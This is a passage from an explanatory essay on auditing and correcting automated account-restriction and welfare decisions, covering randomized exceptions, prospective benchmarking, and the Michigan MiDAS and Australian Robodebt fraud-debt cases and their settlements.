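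An operator that uses a language model may already have some randomness in its decisions. If the model restricts a borderline account in 60% of runs, then p, the probability that it leaves the account unrestricted, is about 0.4. A reviewer can estimate p by rerunning the case repeatedly if the original model is still available. When an account clearly warrants restriction, p will be close to zero. An operator that wants to use this method should choose the probabilities itself and store them in the decision record.

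### Leaving a random 5% of flagged accounts unrestricted

The most direct way to learn what restricted accounts would have done without the restriction is to leave some flagged accounts unrestricted. The operator picks 100 of its 2,000 flagged accounts at random, before anyone reads the files. It marks each one as an exception, so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake it for an error, and tracks what the accounts do for 120 days.

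If ten of the 100 prove harmless, the best estimate is that 10% of all flags, or 200, were wrong in the sense that the account would have done no harm. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%, or roughly 100 to 350 accounts.

The share of exceptions that prove harmless is a different measure from the error rate that reviewers find by reading files, even though both are 10% in the example. If reviewers find errors in only 2% of the flags but 10% of the exceptions prove harmless, either the files lack something important or the reviewers make the same mistakes as the system.

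The exceptions leave 90 abusive accounts active. At $500 of harm each, the figure used earlier for a wrong reversal, they cost $45,000, while sparing ten harmless users a wrong restriction saves only $5,000. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many exceptions and leave about 360 abusive accounts active. The operator should therefore decide beforehand what it would do with each possible result. If it would keep the same threshold whether 5% or 18% of flags were wrong, the experiment isn't worth running.

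An operator can reduce the harm from exceptions by making them only for flags just above the threshold and restricting an exempted account at the first clear sign of abuse. The estimate then applies only to borderline flags. Limiting exempted accounts, such as by capping their messages, would also reduce the harm, but the results would show only how limited accounts behave.

The estimate also assumes that decisions about one account don't affect what other accounts do. D'Amour lists this among the central conditions of the method he explains, and organised abuse can easily violate it. If a fraud ring has 20 accounts and the operator restricts 19, the last one may become inactive or take over the work of the rest. Selecting whole rings at random instead of single accounts would deal with this, if the operator can identify the rings.

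Random exceptions are unacceptable when the possible harm is grave or irreversible, especially since the people at risk never agreed to take part. No operator should leave a random share of accounts that distribute images of child sexual abuse active, or choose at random which credible threats to report to the police. Nor should it let a random share of AI agents continue once they have started to attack a real company's systems. In these cases nobody may ever know how many interventions were unnecessary, and the operator has to rely on the quality of the evidence it had when it acted.

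The operator needs to make exceptions only to decisions that prevent it from seeing whether they were right. Restricting a random share of the 98,000 accounts it left alone would harm their owners and reveal nothing, because the operator can already see what those accounts do.

### Having people decide a random share of cases

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose a less dangerous experiment for government agencies. When an agency adopts an AI tool, its staff decide a random share of cases without it. Engstrom and Ho call this prospective benchmarking, because the agency arranges the comparison in advance instead of trying to work out afterwards how the tool changed its decisions. For example, the US Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, its software for spotting mistakes in draft disability rulings, for a random set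 of cases and compare the results.

Under this arrangement, a person still decides each case, so no abuser escapes merely because of a lottery. The arrangement also keeps staff in practice and gives agencies a standard to hold contractors to, even when a contractor won't explain how its system works.

Having moderators decide flagged cases without seeing the system's score measures how often people disagree with the system. Suppose they review 100 random flags, restrict 85 accounts and leave 15 alone, and nine of those 15 prove harmless. This suggests that moderators would spare about nine harmless users in every 100 flags, but would also leave about six abusers active. The operator still can't tell how many of the 85 restricted accounts were harmless, so the total could be anywhere from nine to 94. Leaving a random sample of flagged accounts unrestricted would have allowed the operator to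 estimate that number directly.

People aren't a perfect standard either. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate New York's judges and found that it outperformed them, apparently because much of the variation in their decisions was noise. When a moderator disagrees with the system, the moderator may simply have been judging less well than usual that day.

Engstrom and Ho describe other weaknesses. Staff who have worked with a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, and so miss what it misses. Staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard to outperform it, and staff who like it may decide as they expect it would. Engstrom and Ho suggest using people who worked for years before the tool arrived, and having teams review cases together. They leave open how many cases to set aside and how often to repeat the exercise. For the abuse-detection system, I would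 permanently set aside a small share of cases, because moderators who learned the work without the tool will eventually leave.

### Information nobody collected, shared errors and rare harms

Some harm is never recorded in the archive. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed appears in the data as not having it. The earlier example assumed that all 490 missed accounts would eventually produce a fraud report. If the victims of 190 of them never complained, the system would appear to have missed 0.31% of the accounts it left alone instead of 0.5%, however long the reviewers waited. A survey of users might find some of these victims, but only if the operator ran it while people still remembered.

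Even a well-documented outcome may depend on how it is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. An operator has the same problem when defining "abuse", and reviewers who change the definition between reviews will measure a change in performance even if the system performs as it did before.

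Reviewers won't find errors they share with the system by reading more. If the classifier and the moderators both read a certain slang as threatening, the moderators will uphold the wrong flags that result. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about biased diagnoses, which existing records alone can't distinguish from real differences between groups of patients, and says that a carefully planned experiment may be necessary. Random exceptions can expose the slang problem if the operator judges the exempted accounts by something other than its moderators' opinion, such as payment records. If the same moderators decide whether an exempted account was abusive, they will repeat their error.

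Most of these remedies fail when the harm is rare. If one flagged account in 10,000 would do something catastrophic, 100 exceptions have about a 1% chance of including such an account, so a clean result means very little. Reviewers could measure the rate only by making enough exceptions to let some catastrophes happen.

Preparation can therefore answer some questions about groups of accounts, but it can never reveal what one particular restricted account would have done.

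| Question about the example system | Can a review answer it? | What it takes, or why it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system follow the rule then in force? | Alone | A complete decision record |
| Would the operator make the same decision today? | Alone | The file and the current rule |
| How many accounts left alone led to reported fraud? | Alone | Enough time for reports to arrive |
| How many restricted accounts would have been harmless? | With preparation | Random exceptions, where the possible harm is tolerable |
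| Would a looser threshold do more good than harm? | With preparation | Random exceptions near the threshold, with recorded probabilities |
| Does a new detector raise false alarms, or do its alarms prevent the harm? | With preparation | A silent run before launch |
| Would people working without the system decide differently? | With preparation | A random share of cases for people to decide |
| What would this particular restricted account have done? | No | Nobody can both restrict an account and leave it alone |
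| How many victims never told anyone? | No | The archive contains no trace of them |
| How many reports of credible threats to the police were unnecessary? | No | Finding out would mean withholding some reports at random |

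## Correcting past decisions and what it costs

A review can show that the operator had no good reason to restrict an account, though not how the account would have been used without the restriction. The operator then has to decide what to do about the restriction. Suppose reviewers in June look at a charity's account that the abuse-detection system restricted on March 1.

| Choice | What happens to the account | When it fits |
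|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision | Nothing changes | The decision was sound and still is |
| Annotate it | The status stays the same, but the record gains the finding | The finding affects how people should read the record |
| Reverse it for the future | The operator lifts the restriction in June | The decision is outdated |
| Undo its effects and compensate | The operator also clears the violation from the account's history, refunds fees since March 1 and pays for losses | The decision was an error |

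Annotation is useful when the operator would make the same decision today for a better reason. The earlier account, for example, was restricted in error under the old threshold but would be correctly restricted under today's. A note stops the operator from counting the mistaken restriction as a first offence.

How far back a correction applies depends on the finding. If a failed look-up caused the restriction, the operator owes the charity for everything since March 1. If the restriction was based on a bank's report that the bank withdrew on April 20, the restriction was sound until then, and the operator owes the owner only for the delay after that date.

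Some effects can't be undone. The charity's appeal is over by June, so the remedy has to be compensation for the donations it lost. And if the error was failing to restrict a fraudster's account, restricting it now won't return the victims' money.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to correct tens of thousands of decisions by an automated system called MiDAS, which issued findings of benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explained that it ran on "logic trees", or fixed branching rules.

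When employers' wage records conflicted with a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the person indicated that they hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The software had no way to judge intent. It billed the person for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then their wages.

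Many of the conflicts came from a formula that averaged a person's income over a whole quarter. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier decision in the same litigation, describes this "income-spreading" formula. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The formula would give her $500 of income in every week, including the eight when she earned nothing.

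The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Grant Bauserman, one of the people accused. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on September 9, 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and then returned his money.

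By 2016, Michigan's auditor general had found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016), and Congressman Sander Levin wanted the state to review every finding since the system began. A first review covered 22,427 cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, and repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people. The state then settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the remaining findings.

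The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review of fraud cases in August 2017. The results below come from its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the last row, which is the sum of the others.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
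| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

The first batch made the system look somewhat worse than it was. If all 22,427 cases in that batch belong in the top row, the agency reversed about 74% of the other cases in that row. Having an investigator involved helped, but 44% is still a terrible reversal rate. Staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software, so a person's involvement didn't guarantee a fresh judgement.

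Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the combined total, so most people accused of fraud depended on the state to reopen their cases.

Reversal removed the fraud accusation and its penalty, but a person could still owe the agency for overpaid benefits. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in all. An earlier update, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported that only 13% of that year's reversals called for a refund, since in many cases the agency had never collected the penalty.

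The same update lists reasons for the 6,872 reversals up to that point, all in cases with some staff involvement. Averaged wages accounted for 72%. In 15%, staff contacted the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5%, the agency had received information after the decision but had not acted on it. Another 5% involved no overpayment, so there could have been no fraud.

A careful review would classify these reasons differently. A fraud finding without an overpayment is a decision-time error. Information that arrived later makes a decision outdated, unless the agency should have asked for it before accusing anyone. Wage averaging is harder to classify. It was a bad rule from the start, even where staff followed it exactly, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular week. But the agency said that the U.S. Department of Labor "subsequently disallowed" the practice,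 which suggests that the rule changed.

Refunds didn't compensate people for the harm they suffered while the state had their money. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The approval came more than nine years after the agency sent Bauserman his bill.

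The settlement also covered a small part of the people affected. The agency attributed about 40,000 wrongful accusations to computer errors. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. But the settlement was for people who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard, as Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains.

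### Finding the copies of a wrong decision

Correcting a decision in one database may leave its effects in place elsewhere. Blanche Jackson of Detroit won an appeal against a fraud finding in 2016, but the state then billed her $4,000.

The MiDAS findings also had effects outside the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo learned the full amount of her supposed debt from her credit report. When she filed for bankruptcy, the agency asked the court in January 2017 not to cancel the debt, citing the alleged fraud. About a month later, it sent her a new determination as part of its review. The agency was therefore relying on the old finding in court while reconsidering it internally.

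People also have to learn about a correction before they can use it. The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk a new determination in October 2016, but the letter came back as undeliverable, like several before it. An operator may likewise fail to reach wrongly restricted users if it contacts them through the accounts it has restricted.

Tracing copies is much easier if the decision record lists every recipient, such as the billing system, the team that looks for linked accounts, outside fraud databases and the police. The organisation can then send each recipient a correction with the original decision's identifier and ask for confirmation that the change was made. Article 19 of the GDPR similarly requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

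Wrong decisions can also end up in training data, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the operator trains its next abuse detector on the example quarter's 2,000 flags, treating every flag as an example of abuse. The 200 wrong flags make up 10% of the examples, and if 60 of them are on charities, the new detector may learn that charity appeals are a sign of abuse. It could then restrict charities even after the operator has repaired the look-up.

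The operator can correct the 200 labels in the training set, but that won't change a model already trained on them. The operator has to retrain the model, or at least test whether the bad labels affected it. One test is to train a second copy without the charity flags and run both copies on new charity accounts. If the first restricts 12% of them and the second 2%, the old errors are probably producing new ones, and the new detector's decisions need review too.

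### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, also rule-based automation, used a shortcut much like Michigan's to claim back welfare payments. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took the income people had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported to the welfare agency. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have hidden income. The government then expected the person to disprove the debt.

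The method was legally flawed because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual average couldn't establish. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no valid basis for a debt calculated this way. The concession undermined every other debt based only on averaging, including any owed by people who really had been overpaid.

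A class action began the same month. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had unlawfully collected, plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The settlement also barred the government from pursuing certain people for invalid debts and included court declarations that some of the decisions were not validly made, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

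That correction returned people's money with interest but paid nothing for the harm the debts had caused them. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, published its final report on the scheme. Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, quotes its description of Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. According to SBS, the 2021 settlement had not taken account of information the commission uncovered. Lawyers for the victims appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

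The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists up to A$60 million more for running the settlement, or up to A$480 per claimant. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028. Someone with unusually large losses may get more from an individual assessment, but the payment would come more than a decade after robodebt began.

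### Reversing a whole class at once

The same choice between speed and accuracy comes up when the operator decides whether to reverse a class of decisions or read each one. Let q be the share of the class that is wrong. As in the earlier test for reopening decisions, c is the cost of reading one, f is the chance that a reader overturns a sound decision, and H is the harm that this does. If readers find every error, both methods correct the same number. Reversing everything saves the reading but also overturns all the sound decisions, so it is cheaper when:

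(1 − q)H < c + fH

With the earlier values ($500 for H, $12 for c and 0.5% for f), the right-hand side is $14.50, so more than 97.1% of the class must be wrong, which is true of few classes. If overturning a sound decision did only $50 of harm, the threshold would fall to 75.5%. Michigan reversed 85% of the computer-decided cases, which is above that threshold.

Of the 400 charity flags with a failed look-up, 60 were wrong, so reversing all 400 would also lift restrictions on 340 abusers. Reading all 400 cases would be better, but the operator can first repair the look-up and rerun it on all of them. That would identify the 60 registered charities without anyone reading a message.

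As a compromise, Michigan staff reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. This put the burden on the party that wanted the accusation to stand. Suspending collection also limited further harm during the review. Staff reviewed 14,454 cases in about the first four months of 2017. At that rate, the 40,195 cases decided by computer would have taken 11 months.

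Sometimes the cause of an error means that every affected decision has to be reversed, even if some were correct. The Australian government had no legal basis for debts it calculated from averaged income, so it had to withdraw them, even where a payslip might have proved a similar debt. It could still have started again with proper evidence. But a shared cause doesn't justify imposing new restrictions on everyone affected. If a bug caused a system to leave 5,000 accounts alone without checking them, restricting them all would punish their owners for the operator's mistake, so each account needs its own check.

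A correction can be quick when the cause is recent and known. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. It attributed the suspensions to "an issue" and said it was restoring the accounts and working through the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) gives the duration as two hours and 42 minutes and says that affected users received an email. OpenAI is unlikely to have reviewed the accounts one by one in that time.

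Restoring access is much easier than repaying a seized tax refund, and a suspension that is only a few hours old has few copies to trace. Even so, the correction may have missed some people. In a forum post titled *Account Suspension Appeal*, a user claimed to have lost an account in the same incident and to have heard nothing after days of appeals. Nobody has verified this, and the suspension may have had another cause. But a bulk correction depends on a correct list of affected decisions, so the operator needs to let anyone missing from the list request an individual review.

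### When a decision should stay settled

People act on decisions. A seller whose account passes a check may order stock, and a hospital treats a patient once the insurer approves. Finality is the principle that a settled decision should stand unless there is a recognised reason to reopen it. Two American rules apply this principle very differently when new information arrives.

The first concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. An insurer could approve a hospital admission, then look at the patient's later records and decide that the admission hadn't been necessary. In April 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, adopted a rule that bars insurers from reopening an approved inpatient admission on the basis of clinical information obtained after the approval. They can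 still reopen it for an obvious error or fraud. The agency reasoned that an admission depends on what the physician knew at the time, so a patient's quick recovery doesn't make it wrong.

Social Security's rules give later information much more weight. The Social Security Administration can reopen a decision about retirement or disability insurance for any reason within 12 months of the first notice, and for good cause within four years. Good cause includes new and material evidence. For Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money, the four-year limit is reduced to two. The agency can reopen a decision at any time if there was fraud. Under the retirement and disability rules, it can also correct an unfavorable decision at any time if the mistake is clerical or obvious from the evidence it had.

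The nature of the decision explains much of the difference. A hospital admission is a judgement under uncertainty, and by the time anyone has better information, the hospital has already provided the care. A disability claim depends largely on facts about a person that existed all along, such as when an illness began. An old medical file can settle those facts years later, and an uncorrected mistake may reduce the person's income for decades.

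Under Social Security's rules, a change in how the agency interprets the law isn't, by itself, good cause to reopen a decision, so after the first 12 months, a decision outdated only because of a new interpretation will normally stand. This protects the agency from reopening millions of cases whenever a court or an official reads a rule differently, but it leaves two people with identical claims on different incomes because one applied earlier.

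Time limits can let an operator avoid correcting decisions that harmed people, and they are hard to defend when a person didn't know that the time had started to run. In 2016 the Michigan governor's office said that state law prevented it from reviewing fraud findings more than a year old. According to Levin, the Department of Labor said that this limit didn't apply to cases that the state had handled in breach of federal rules. The state agency also at first rejected an appeal by Teddy Broe as late, although it had sent its notices to an online account that he had stopped using. It later reconsidered and returned his money.

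A fair policy for account restrictions would set different time limits for corrections that hurt the user and corrections that help them. The operator could have, say, 12 months to use ordinary new information to reopen a decision that favored the user, with no limit if fraud comes to light. A wrongly restricted user could seek a correction for as long as the record exists, since nobody else has a strong interest in keeping the error.

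### Staff time, private data and new mistakes

Reading all 2,000 flags in the example quarter at $12 each costs $24,000. The review can also delay other decisions, which may matter more than the expense. Suppose four moderators each handle 30 cases a day, and 110 new cases arrive daily. The operator moves one moderator to the review for 20 working days to re-read 600 old decisions. The other three can handle only 90 new cases a day, so the backlog grows to 400 by the time she returns. The full team can then reduce it by only ten a day, so clearing it takes another 40 days.

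Over those 60 days, the backlog averages 200 cases, which adds up to 12,000 days of waiting, or 20 days for each old decision she re-read. Some of those waiting are wrongly restricted too. A team working close to capacity therefore needs temporary reviewers, or a screening step that reduces the reading, before it starts a large review.

Each added reviewer also exposes private messages to another person. With the screen described earlier, two independent reviewers would each read the messages of about 1,950 people who had done nothing wrong. The operator can hide names, show only the messages relevant to the rule, and log who opened each file, but a message is fully protected only if no reviewer reads it.

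Reviewers also make new mistakes. If they overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, they would wrongly clear about nine abusers when reviewing the 1,800 correct flags. The operator can reduce this number by having a second person confirm every reversal. This adds little work, because only about one flag in ten reaches the second reader.

### Written findings and the fear of lawsuits

An honest review produces a written admission that the operator was wrong, which someone may use in court. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI, for example, a plaintiff could cite O'Leary's letter about the newer referral protocol as evidence that a better standard was feasible all along. OpenAI could answer that improving a rule after a tragedy doesn't make the old one negligent. Either way, a lawyer advising the company on a second review might well prefer that it not record any past decision as an error.

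American evidence law offers limited protection. In federal courts, Rule 407 generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence. Many courts still admit a company's own analysis of what went wrong. A company therefore takes less legal risk by changing its rule than by explaining why the old one failed, although other operators need that explanation.

This kind of fear can distort a review without stopping it. Managers may keep conclusions out of the log, route everything through lawyers to keep it confidential, or choose the finding that carries the least liability. Even promising a review carries some risk, as British Columbia's suit over allegedly undelivered reforms shows. Such risks might help explain why OpenAI has said nothing publicly about the re-examination Solomon described, but there is no direct evidence of its reasons.

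The usual reply is that leaving errors unreviewed is worse, because they keep doing harm and the evidence of them exists anyway. In the Cahoo litigation, an agency witness gave her opinion that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. The judge noticed that the system's log marked the relevant steps, which were seconds apart, as "batch", the label for changes that MiDAS made automatically. That log would have existed even if the agency had avoided a review.

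This reply is true for society but may not be for the operator. Suppose an error does $1 million of harm a year, and the operator has to compensate the victims only if the error becomes known. A review after one year would cost the operator $1 million in compensation. If it stays quiet for five years, it will owe $5 million, but only if somebody else exposes the error. Staying quiet is cheaper on average for the operator if the chance of exposure is below 20%, even though the harm to the victims grows from $1 million to $5 million.

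Robodebt can support arguments both for and against reviewing past decisions. The Royal Commission's work led to an appeal that cost the government another A$475 million, which is what a cautious lawyer would fear. But most of that money compensates people for harm they had already suffered, so the inquiry moved the cost from them to the government that caused it.

Blameless reports are one proposed remedy. The people involved describe what happened, and the organisation agrees not to punish honest mistakes so that it learns about them. In American aviation, for example, pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations. An employer's promise protects its staff, but the employer can still be sued. In American health care, a 2005 law addresses this by making certain safety analyses confidential and keeping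 them out of court, while leaving the patient's original medical record available. The same division could work for AI decisions. Victims would keep access to the inputs, the output and the action taken, while the reviewers' candid discussion of causes would be protected. However, operators might label embarrassing facts as analysis to withhold them.

Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the operator, but they are only as independent as their contract allows. An operator that wants people to believe a favorable result should let the reviewer choose which records to read. It should also give up any veto over publication, like the one Anthropic had over METR's earlier review. The operator also has to accept that more outsiders will see its users' messages.

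A legal duty to disclose errors changes the calculation more directly. If operators had to notify everyone affected by a confirmed error, an honest company would no longer be at a disadvantage against a silent competitor. But if the duty begins only when an operator finds an error, the operator has a reason not to look. The law would also have to require operators to search for errors by a set date and publish how many decisions they reviewed and reversed. In the example above, the operator has a reason to review voluntarily only once the chance of exposure passes 20%, and a mandatory search could raise that chance well above 20%.
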